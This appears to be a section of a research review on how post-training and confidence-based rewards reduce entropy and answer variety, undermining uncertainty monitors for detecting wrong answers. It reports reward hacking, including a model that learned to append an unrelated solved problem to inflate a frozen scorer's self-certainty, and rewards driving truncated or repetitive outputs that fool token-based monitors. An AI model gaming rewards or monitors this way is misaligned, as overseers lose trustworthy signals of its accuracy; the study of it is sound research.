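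## How post-training shrinks entropy and the variety of answers

Besides making models overconfident, post-training can narrow the range of an uncertainty signal until most answers get nearly the same score. Semantic entropy is the clearest example. It is zero whenever all the sampled answers to a question have the same meaning, whether they are right or wrong, so recalibration cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones when both score zero.

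SFT and preference training narrow the range of a model's answers by teaching it to answer in much the same way each time. RLVR narrows it by shifting probability towards solutions that pass a check. How much this harms a monitor depends on how well the remaining differences separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Wrong answers that every sample repeats

Suppose a model's samples all agree on 40 of 100 questions, and 10 of those 40 shared answers are wrong. Semantic entropy is zero for all 40, so even at its strictest setting the monitor accepts them and flags only the other 60. The error rate among accepted answers therefore cannot fall below 25%. The monitor may still be useful, since the other 60 answers probably contain more errors, but no threshold on semantic entropy can bring the error rate down to 5% if an operator needs that.

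The error rate among unanimous answers can be this high in practice. *Semantic Energy* (2025) examined questions on which all of Qwen3-8B's samples had the same meaning. About 25% of these answers were wrong on TriviaQA, and 44% on a second dataset. A score computed from the model's logits (the raw numbers it converts into probabilities) recovered some of the lost information, with an AUROC of 0.62 on TriviaQA and 0.67 on the other dataset. This signal is still weak, since a threshold that accepted 95% of the right answers on TriviaQA would also have accepted 87% of the wrong ones.

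*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that the share of hallucinated answers with unanimous samples ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of financial documents. Among unanimous cases, hallucinated answers had a higher median token-level uncertainty than sound ones on six of seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of the unanimous hallucinations had lower uncertainty than the median for sound answers, so a monitor that also used token probabilities would still miss many of them.

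### Answer variety before and after alignment

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared models at different stages of training to find out how much of this comes from post-training. In the main experiment, Liu sampled ten answers of up to 40 tokens from Qwen3-14B for each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Liu put two answers in the same group if they shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. All ten answers fell into a single group on 40% of the questions. When Liu instead grouped answers by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, this happened on 79% of the questions.

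The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, with groups based on character pairs.

| Signal | Questions with one group | Other questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.500 | 0.572 | 0.548 |
| Token entropy | 0.603 | 0.587 | 0.599 |

The 0.500 is true by construction, so the 0.572 is more informative. Semantic entropy predicted errors poorly even when the samples differed, so unanimity explains only part of its failure on this dataset. Token entropy did better but would not make a good monitor either. Its AUROC for the same model and dataset was 0.49 and 0.52 in other experiments in the paper, and the result depended partly on how Liu graded the answers.

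The strongest evidence that post-training reduces variety comes from comparing post-trained models with their base versions, using the same grouping method for both. Liu did this on 200 of the questions.

| Model | Training | Questions with one group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | Full post-training | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
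| Mistral-7B | SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral-7B (Zephyr) | SFT and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu 3) | SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Collapse was also rare in two other post-trained models, at 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.0% for Mistral's own instruction-tuned 7B model. It was severe only in Qwen3-14B, and the other results show that a model can keep most of its variety through SFT and preference training.

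Liu identifies DPO as the main cause, but the evidence is thin. In the Mistral-7B chain, SFT and DPO each reduced the average number of groups by about 0.6, and the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is five more questions out of 200. In the Tulu 3 chain, the number of groups rose slightly after SFT. Qwen has not published an SFT-only version of its model, so the largest drop in the table can't be broken down by stage.

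*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) suggests that the stage at which diversity collapses depends on the training recipe. It followed two lines of models, Think and Instruct, through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The Think models lost 62% of the base model's diversity during SFT, which left little for DPO to remove. The Instruct models lost 38% during SFT, and their diversity collapsed mainly at DPO. The paper links the early loss in the Think models to training on answers from only two teacher models.

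In the same study, the variety of wording held steady or increased while the variety of meaning fell, so skimming a few sampled answers may not reveal the problem. But some of the lost variety may never have helped catch errors. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and found much less variety in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. Larger tuned models generally showed less variety than smaller ones. A story has no correct setting or plot, so the variety lost there did not reflect doubt about facts.

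### How far the result depends on the method

The share of questions with unanimous answers depends heavily on how "the same answer" is defined. Liu also grouped the answers to the 200 questions with three language-inference models, the usual method for semantic entropy. Only 6% to 9% of the questions then had a single group, compared with 28.5% when answers were grouped by character pairs. The 6% to 9% range is probably too low, because the inference models often treated paraphrases as different answers.

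These entailment-based versions still had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.51. Liu takes this as evidence that uniform answers are the limiting factor and that better grouping would not help. But over 90% of the questions had more than one group under this method, so unanimous samples can't be the main reason it failed. It seems more likely that it failed because the spurious groups add noise and because TruthfulQA selects for the learned falsehoods that uncertainty signals tend to miss anyway.

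The 79% figure needs particular caution. Raising the similarity threshold for merging two answers can only split groups, so it should lower the share of questions with one group. But in the main experiment, the reported share rose from 60% to 92% as the threshold went from 0.80 to 0.90. In two smaller experiments it fell, so the paper must contain an error in at least one of these sets of numbers. Liu also tried two embedding models on 50 questions and found shares of 78% and 92%, but the number of groups per question was almost uncorrelated between them (0.03). Most questions had one group under both models, but the exceptions differed.

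The share of questions whose answers all fell into one group also depends on answer length. On 50 questions, it fell from 32% to 10% when Liu raised the limit from 40 to 100 tokens, and to 8% at 200 tokens. Part of this drop occurs because longer texts have more room to differ in wording. Sampling at a higher temperature also lowered the share, from 62% at a temperature of 0.3, but it was still 38% at 1.5.

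An operator therefore needs to measure unanimity with the same model, answer length and grouping method that the monitor will use. Liu suggests treating sampling-based signals as unreliable if all sampled answers fall into one group on more than 5% of questions. The error rate on those questions is a better guide, because unanimity isn't a problem for the monitor if the model is unanimous only when it is right.

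Token entropy also shrinks. In the Mistral-7B chain, it fell from 1.18 in the base model to 1.06 after SFT and 0.78 after DPO. Average token entropy fell by 34% over the chain and average semantic entropy by 13%, which does not support Liu's argument that DPO leaves token entropy mostly intact while answer variety collapses. Token entropy has the practical advantage of rarely being exactly zero, so it can still rank answers that semantic entropy treats as identical.

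Text that a model has already written can also lower its uncertainty, without any change in training. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied long answers by Qwen3 models and separated the first false claim in a run from the false claims directly after it. The later claims had 28% to 34% lower semantic entropy and were nearly four times as numerous (10,900 against 2,858). Once a false claim is in the text, the model conditions on it, so the claims that follow from it become more predictable. When a monitor that scores individual claims flags one, the next few are therefore worth checking too, even if their own scores are below the alarm threshold.

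### Why rewarding correctness concentrates probability

Most of the RLVR studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several solutions to a problem, and each gets a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Each solution's training signal, called its advantage, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A wrong solution gets the same advantage whether or not the model was confident in it.

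Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that this leads to overconfidence by design. Their proposition is that, without a term that protects entropy, any optimal model puts all its probability on one correct solution. This is too strong, because the expected reward is the total probability of all correct solutions, so a model that splits its probability between two of them scores as well as one that always writes the same one. The argument does establish that a fully collapsed model can earn the maximum reward, so the objective does not reward variety.

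The way models learn explains why they tend to collapse anyway. Suppose a model has three possible solutions to a problem. A and B are right and have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, while C is wrong and has a probability of 0.2. The expected reward is 0.8. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each solution's logit changes in proportion to

p · (r − 0.8),

where p is the solution's probability and r its reward. This gives 0.12 for A, 0.04 for B and −0.16 for C, so A's logit rises three times as fast as B's even though both are right. After one large step (five times these amounts), the probabilities are 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. The chance of a right solution has gone up from 0.80 to 0.94, but B has become rarer and the entropy has dropped from 0.95 to 0.68.

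*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule that the change in entropy depends on the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. Entropy falls when likely tokens have high advantages, and rises when unlikely ones do. In the paper's experiments, the covariance stayed mostly positive, so entropy kept falling. A positive covariance also means that the model already tends to favour what is right, which is the relationship a monitor relies on. RLVR removes uncertainty quickly early in training because confidence is then a good guide to correctness.

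The researchers trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, with nothing to hold entropy up. Performance R and entropy H closely followed

R = −a · exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the data. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.7, for example, performance would be 52% at an entropy of 0.6, 59% at 0.1 and 60% at zero, the highest it could go. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. A threshold on token entropy could therefore become obsolete very early in a training run.

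This relation describes averages and does not show whether entropy still ranks individual answers. It also does not always hold in RLVR. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adjustable bonus that kept entropy near its starting value. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, still rose and ended higher than without the bonus. Raising the limit on how far one update can increase a token's probability also prevented entropy from collapsing, while less varied training problems made the collapse worse.

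Sampling at a higher temperature can restore some of the lost entropy. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained by RLVR. On AMC23, another mathematics competition, the trained model's entropy was 0.22 at a temperature of 0.6. At 0.9, it was 0.47, about the same as the base model's at 0.6. An operator who relies on agreement between samples could also raise the temperature, but would need graded answers to find out whether the extra disagreement occurs mainly on wrong answers.

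### Measurements of confidence under RLVR

Ma and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence on AIME 2024 during GRPO training. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A version of expected calibration error that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model became more accurate, which by itself should have reduced overconfidence. The paper defines confidence as plain sequence probability, but long solutions could hardly average 0.88 on that measure, so the figures probably come from a length-adjusted version.

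These numbers show a change in scale and a loss of range but little about discrimination. Jin and colleagues come closer to measuring it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave right solutions a clearly higher average log-probability per token than wrong ones. After GRPO, both averages were higher and the gap between them was smaller. Pushing entropy down further narrowed the gap more, while an entropy bonus preserved more of it. This suggests that the monitor would lose discrimination but doesn't prove it, because a smaller gap could separate right from wrong just as well if the scores within each group also became less spread out. An AUROC would settle the question, but the comparison doesn't include one.

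Entropy also fell more on problems like those in the training data than on other tasks, which is another reason to set a separate threshold for each kind of task.

The Amazon study *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, compared RLVR with SFT on tasks where the model chooses from a few options. It used 500 training examples per task and took the probability of the final answer token as the model's confidence. The table gives accuracy and ECE for Qwen3-8B. CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA are multiple-choice tests, and in the other two datasets the model judges whether a prompt is safe.

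| Dataset | Starting model | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.6%, 0.072 | 91.8%, 0.043 | 94.4%, 0.049 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 |
| XSTest | 83.6%, 0.155 | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 |

GRPO lowered the ECE on all four datasets, but mainly because the model made fewer mistakes, as with DPO on Qwen3-4B. The model was almost certain of every answer before and after GRPO, so its ECE stayed close to its error rate (0.135 and 13.8% on XSTest after GRPO). In this case, the model was already so overconfident before RLVR that its confidence had little room to rise.

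The study also explains why the final token's probability is a poor measure of doubt. When the researchers sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models, between 95% and nearly 100% of the final tokens had a probability above 0.99. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option, the model switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases, again with near certainty. The final token's probability therefore reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an option, so a monitor has to measure doubt about the reasoning itself from earlier tokens or by comparing several attempts.

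The comparison between SFT and RLVR is partly confounded because the SFT models answered immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. The swapping experiment suggests that reasoning alone can push the final probability towards 1, so the difference in training objective may explain only part of SFT's advantage.

### When entropy should track correctness

In some models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, entropy is quite informative about whether an answer is right. *Think Just Enough* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) measured average token entropy in three reasoning models, GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3-30B, on two years of AIME problems and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Wrong answers had higher entropy in all nine combinations of model and test, by 0.66 to 1.95 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed with equal spread,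 this corresponds to an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.92. On GPQA, Qwen3-30B averaged 0.40 bits on right answers and 0.56 on wrong ones.

Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Sharma and Chopra describe as lacking this kind of reinforcement learning, had an average entropy of 0.242 on right answers and 0.255 on wrong ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). They conclude that advanced post-training makes entropy useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

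This is evidence against the idea that RLVR always ruins entropy as a signal. All three reasoning models had higher entropy than Llama on GPQA. But the study compares different models, so it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from differences in size, data or reasoning length. The largest effects also come from AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, and GPT-OSS 120B got only about four of the 2024 problems wrong on its first attempt. The results are compatible with those of Jin and colleagues if RLVR reduces the separation in a given model but leaves enough for a monitor to use.

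*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which falling entropy should indicate progress towards the right answer. At each step of its reasoning, a model has a probability distribution over final answers. If a step lowers the entropy of that distribution, the model has become more certain, but possibly of a wrong answer. For example, a model that goes from 50% to 90% on a wrong answer, with the rest on the right one, lowers its entropy from 0.69 to 0.33 nats.

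The condition is that steps which lower entropy must also, on average, raise the probability of a right answer:

E[Δ_k | δ_k > 0] ≥ ε_k > 0.

Here δ_k is the fall in answer entropy at step k, and Δ_k is the increase in the log-probability of a correct answer. Individual steps can break the pattern as long as it holds on average. Pretraining does not guarantee the pattern, because it rewards predictable text whether or not it leads to the truth. Training on reasoning that ends in correct answers should encourage the pattern, as should rewarding solutions that pass a check.

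For 16 models, the researchers computed the correlation between answer entropy and the surprisal (negative log-probability) of the right answer over the course of each solution. A positive value means the right answer became more likely as the model became more certain. The table shows the six families for which they tested both a base and an instruction-tuned version. The MATH problems are competition algebra and are much harder than the GSM8K problems.

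| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned | MATH, base | MATH, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.53 | 0.52 | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |

Tuning improved the correlation in every row. These models were reasoning step by step, so the result is consistent with base models being well calibrated when they answer directly. The correlation was weaker on the harder problems, where it stayed near zero in the two 3-billion-parameter models even after tuning. The paper concludes that entropy stops tracking correctness when a task exceeds a model's ability.

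The main exception is a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with a correlation of 0.80 on GSM8K and −0.77 on MATH. The paper attributes this to difficulty too, but algebra is unlikely to be harder for a specialized reasoning model than for the tuned Gemma-2-2B. The experiment capped solution length and put unreadable answers in their own category, so cut-off solutions may have contributed. The model is also the only one in the results table that the paper lists as trained with reinforcement learning, so the effect of RLVR on the correlation remains largely untested.

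A monitor compares finished answers to different questions, whereas this correlation follows a single solution over time. Liu's results suggest that the same conditions matter for both. On GSM8K, which Qwen3-14B mostly solves, the highest token entropy in an answer detected errors with an AUROC of 0.72. Accuracy rose from 84.4% to 93.2% when the model answered only the half of the questions with the lowest entropy. On TruthfulQA, token entropy tended to be higher in correct answers than in wrong ones in 12 of the 24 categories that Liu analysed.

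Even the good result on GSM8K may reflect the difficulty of the problems more than any uncertainty that only entropy can detect. Answer length detected errors with an AUROC of 0.85, because the model wrote more on harder problems, and accuracy was 96.0% on the half of the questions with the shortest answers. Combining entropy with length gave almost no improvement over length alone.

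## Rewarding a model for its own confidence

RLVR concentrates a model's probability on a few answers, but it checks whether those answers are right. Some developers drop the check and reward the model for being confident. Reference answers are expensive and become harder to obtain as problems approach the limits of human expertise, whereas developers can measure a model's confidence on any problem. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey such methods in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* and warn that rewards become more vulnerable to miscalibration and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence.

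This is the most direct test of an uncertainty-based monitor, because the training reward and the monitor's signal are the same number.

### Monitor signals as rewards

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares the main rewards of this kind. In the table, T is the number of tokens in a solution, y_t is the token the model wrote at step t, p_t is the model's distribution over the next token at that step, H is entropy, and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

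| Reward | Formula | Matching monitor signal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ p_t) | Close relative of token entropy |
| Negative token entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(p_t) | Token entropy |
| Sequence probability | Π p_t(y_t) | Sequence probability |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σ log p_t(y_t) | Perplexity |
| Majority agreement | 1 if the answer is the most common among N samples, otherwise 0 | Agreement |

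KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For a vocabulary of V tokens,

KL(U ‖ p) = −log V − (1/V) Σ log p(v), summed over all tokens v.

With only two tokens, self-certainty is 0 when their probabilities are equal, 0.51 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, and 1.61 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. Negative entropy in the same three cases is −0.69, −0.33 and −0.06, and it cannot exceed zero. Two answers can therefore differ clearly in self-certainty even when both have entropies close to zero.

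### Why the update ignores correctness

He and colleagues derive what happens when majority agreement is the reward. Training maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The optimum multiplies the reference model's probability for each solution by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Solutions that end in the majority answer have a reward of 1, so they gain a factor of e^(1/β), while all others keep a factor of 1. If the majority answer has probability p, the update changes it to

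p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, a majority answer that starts with probability 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong majority answer gains probability just as quickly as a right one.

Each update adds the same amount, 1/β, to the log-odds of every majority answer. If real training worked exactly like this, the questions would stay in the same order. An answer that starts at 0.60 reaches 0.97 after three updates, still ahead of the one now at 0.93, so only the scale would change. But an agreement monitor estimates these probabilities from a handful of samples. After three updates, ten samples would all agree 72% of the time on the first question and 49% on the second. After six, the figures would be 98% and 96%, and the monitor would need thousands of samples per question to tell the two apart reliably.

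He and colleagues prove that repeated updates drive p to 1. The final model is the starting model restricted to solutions that end in the first majority answer. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises its probability, but the proof also requires each update to cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum. Only the stated speed requires updates that reach their optimum exactly. With such updates, 1 − p is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each time, which is 0.37 for β = 1. If each update covers only a tenth of the distance, the end point is the same, but the multiplier for β = 1 is 0.94.

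The assumptions held in a small test on four separate mathematics problems, with 1,024 samples per update. The majority answer never changed, and its share of the samples rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% in 50 steps.

The derivation also uses the current model as the reference for each new update. If the penalty were always measured against the original model, with β = 1, the answer's probability in the example would stop rising at 0.64. Penalties in practice are much weaker. He et al. tried β = 0.005, which delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. With that β, e^(1/β) is e^200, so even a fixed reference model lets almost all the probability concentrate on one answer.

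Drawing more samples for the vote does not help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers questions with two possible answers. If the model gives the right one with probability at most 1/2 − γ, the majority of m samples is wrong with probability at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²). For γ = 0.1, that probability is at least 72% with 64 samples and 99% with 256. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder, so this reward is least reliable on hard problems, where a monitor would be most useful.

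### Accuracy rises and then falls

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 competition mathematics problems, using the majority answer among eight samples as the answer key. On three test sets from AIME and AMC, accuracy initially rose at least as much as it did in training with the true answers. It then fell, while agreement with the majority kept rising. A monitor that raised an alarm when agreement was low would have raised fewer alarms as the model got worse.

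Better settings delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of samples for five rewards, and nearly every run eventually deteriorated. The most stable combination for majority agreement lasted until about step 1,000, or roughly four passes through the data. Taking more samples per problem made runs collapse sooner. Runs with 32 samples collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while those with eight or fewer lasted the whole first pass. This fits the analysis of voting, since a larger sample pushes the model more steadily towards whichever answer leads.

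*CoRE* (2026) explains why training can help at first even when the majority answer is wrong. For example, 20% of samples might give the same wrong answer, 10% the right one, and 70% various other wrong answers. The 70% correctly receive zero reward, so most of the rewards are correct. Once the model has shifted all its probability to the most common wrong answer, every sample is wrongly rewarded. In their experiment, He and colleagues found that the share of samples with a correct reward, which they call reward accuracy, fell along with test accuracy.

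How soon this happens depends on the starting model. Reward accuracy collapsed by step 40 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 0.8 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Across seven models, the ones that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary RLVR. For this reason, He and colleagues propose using the collapse step to measure how well a model's initial confidence matches correctness. Computing reward accuracy requires the true answers, although they describe the measure as needing no answer key.

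### How each signal fails

The five rewards failed in three ways. Self-certainty and majority agreement declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data. Sequence probability, which favours short texts, led to very short answers. Token entropy and average log-probability led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and so lowers the average entropy. If a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.50, adding 300 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.02 each brings the average down to 0.14.

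A reward's formula does not fully determine how training fails. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on programming problems with four confidence rewards, each an average over tokens. All four shortened the model's responses, from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. With rewards from real test cases, responses stayed at about 5,300 tokens. Words typical of reasoning also became much rarer under the confidence rewards, so the model probably raised its average confidence by leaving out exploratory passages, where it is least certain of the next token. Repetition also increased, though from a very low level.

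Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, again rose and then fell. With token entropy as the reward, it peaked at 16.6% at step 30, slightly above the 15.4% that ordinary RLVR reached at step 100. With self-certainty as the reward, it had fallen to 9.3% by step 200, the worst result on code, although accuracy on mathematics had declined slowly under the same reward.

The same pressure makes prose formulaic. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the reward is the log-probability that a fixed model assigns to each token, the best policy is always to write that model's most likely next token, a result the paper calls triviality bias. The reward still slightly improved a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on most writing tests, for instance from 83.1 to 84.5 on a test of long texts. This again suggests that limited training of this kind can help.

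A token-based monitor would give truncated or repetitive answers good scores for the same reasons they earned high reward in training. Simple checks on length and repetition can catch many of these cases. The slow decline under majority agreement is harder to notice because the answers may look normal.

A related reward held up better under training. He et al. trained two Qwen3 base models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each model judged whether its own expression met the rules and was rewarded when it judged that it did, a signal similar to P(True). Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, as the models exploited mistakes in their own checking, but it recovered to above 0.5 while true accuracy kept rising. Both models also ended up more accurate than when trained with average log-probability as the reward. However, checking an expression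 is much easier than finding one, so the result may not extend to questions where a model has no easy way to check its answer. The smaller model also succeeded with only one of two checking prompts.

### What training does to a single problem

To see whether these rewards correct mistakes or just strengthen existing answers, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, with average log-probability as the reward. They then checked the model's answer when it always writes the most likely token. Over 100 passes, that answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer, whether or not it was correct.

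The outcome depended mainly on whether the sample with the highest confidence was usually right. This kind of training therefore relies on confidence to rank different solutions to the same problem. Once the model almost always writes the solution it is most confident in, the ranking provides no further information, and the remaining errors are on problems where a wrong solution had the highest confidence. A monitor has to compare answers to different problems, so it could still catch these errors if the model's confidence in them stayed lower than in correct answers. But training raises confidence in wrong answers too.

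### Self-certainty as a relative reward

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, the method with the most encouraging results. Intuitor replaces the correctness check in GRPO with self-certainty, so a solution's advantage depends on how its self-certainty compares with that of the other solutions to the same problem.

Training Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor on 7,500 mathematics problems, without their answers, raised its accuracy from 67.3% to 79.2% on GSM8K and from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH500. GRPO with the true answers reached 82.6% and 63.6%. Intuitor also raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 9.3% to 15.3%, although the training data contained no code. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench after GRPO was 8.5%.

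Zhao and colleagues compared Intuitor with maximizing self-certainty directly, using its negative as the training loss. Under direct maximization, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed, whereas Intuitor remained stable. Direct maximization can raise the score by sharpening the distribution at every token of an existing solution, good or bad. Intuitor treats the scores as fixed weights and only changes how likely the model is to write each solution. If self-certainty rises by the same amount for all solutions to a problem, their advantages don't change, so training doesn't reinforce a general increase in confidence.

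Relative weighting can still be exploited. In a version with a frozen scorer, the original base model computed self-certainty throughout training. Around step 100, the model in training learned to append an unrelated, already solved problem to its answer. This raised the score, but responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The problem did not appear when the current model computed the score. Keeping an old copy of a model as a monitor therefore offers little protection if training also rewards high scores from that copy.

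Intuitor may not be stable over long training runs either. Its main runs lasted 58 steps for the smaller models and 117 for the larger ones, compared with 1,000 in He and colleagues' longest experiment. When the learning rate was three times higher than the one the researchers chose, a 7-billion-parameter model improved briefly and then deteriorated. Jin and colleagues' code experiments also used self-certainty as a relative reward, and accuracy still fell.

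### Why small training sets can still gain

Whether training collapses depends strongly on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, using majority agreement as the reward. Runs with 128 or fewer problems remained stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. With 32 problems, the model's samples soon agreed almost completely, but accuracy on those problems stayed high.

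This makes it feasible to train a model on the test questions themselves without showing it the answers, which is called test-time training. When He and colleagues did this with the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy on those problems rose and then levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved.

A more extreme experiment used 32 training problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of its samples. After about 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on every problem, and agreement was approaching 100%. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still went up. An agreement monitor would have passed nearly all the wrong answers to the training problems, and an operator who relied on the two benchmarks would have concluded that the model had improved.

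Training would explain the gains elsewhere if it also sharpens the model's answers to other problems. In a related test, He and colleagues trained on six problems, one at a time, where the most confident sample was usually wrong. The model's answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. Sharpening helps on problems where confidence already favours the right solution, even if it favours wrong ones on the training problems.

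He and colleagues suggest that small sets change the model only locally. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more precise explanation using a simplified model, in which every problem has two possible answers. The log-odds of one answer to problem i are

z_i = u_i + λv,

where u_i affects only that problem, v affects all of them, and λ is the strength of the shared influence. For example, v could be a preference for a certain number or answer format. With N problems, each u_i gets only 1/N of the training signal, while v collects the signal from every problem.

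With three samples per vote, a problem whose leading answer has probability p moves towards that answer at a rate proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

A small shared bias grows while the problems are undecided, with probabilities between 0.21 and 0.79, and shrinks once they are more certain. In a larger training set, each problem takes longer to leave the undecided range, so the shared bias has more time to grow. It takes over when N exceeds about

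N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln(F*/F₀)),

where δ is the initial size of the bias, F₀ is the initial value of F, and F* = 0.096 is its value at the edge of the undecided range. With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, chosen here for illustration, the limit is about 660 problems if the leading answers start at 0.60, and about 3,400 if they start at 0.70.

Above the limit, the model gives the same answer to every problem. Agreement is then complete, so no agreement threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones. In a small transformer, removing the shared direction prevented this collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back, which supports the mechanism. However, Ding's numerical predictions for that network underestimated how often it would collapse. A model that starts out confident is less likely to collapse this way, but its initial answers may still be wrong.

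### How well the signal still ranks answers

Zhao and colleagues measured discrimination by comparing self-certainty for right and wrong responses on MATH500 with a Mann–Whitney test, which relies on the same pairwise ranking as the AUROC. Intuitor raised confidence overall, but self-certainty also separated right from wrong responses more clearly under Intuitor than under GRPO. Over this short run, self-certainty remained a useful signal while serving as the reward, although an operator would have needed a new threshold. The model was still performing well when tested, so the result doesn't show whether the signal would remain useful in the later stages, when accuracy falls.

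Jin et al. also compared the certainty of right and wrong programs after 105 steps. By step 100, the four confidence rewards had raised self-certainty from 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2, compared with 24.5 under ordinary RLVR. A threshold set before training would therefore have been out of date, however well self-certainty still ranked right programs above wrong ones. He et al. tracked the correlation between confidence and correctness for three of the rewards. It was relatively high when they sampled at a higher temperature during training, which also delayed collapse.

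Training a model repeatedly on its own outputs, without a reinforcement learning reward, creates a related pressure. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) finds that the level of confidence and its discrimination move independently in this setting. One variant used focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already predicts well, and had better discrimination than the standard method but worse calibration. Choosing a new temperature without labels reduced the variant's ECE from 0.147 to 0.094, close to the standard method's 0.090, and kept its advantage in discrimination. Much of the damage to the variant's calibration was therefore a shift in the scale of its confidence.

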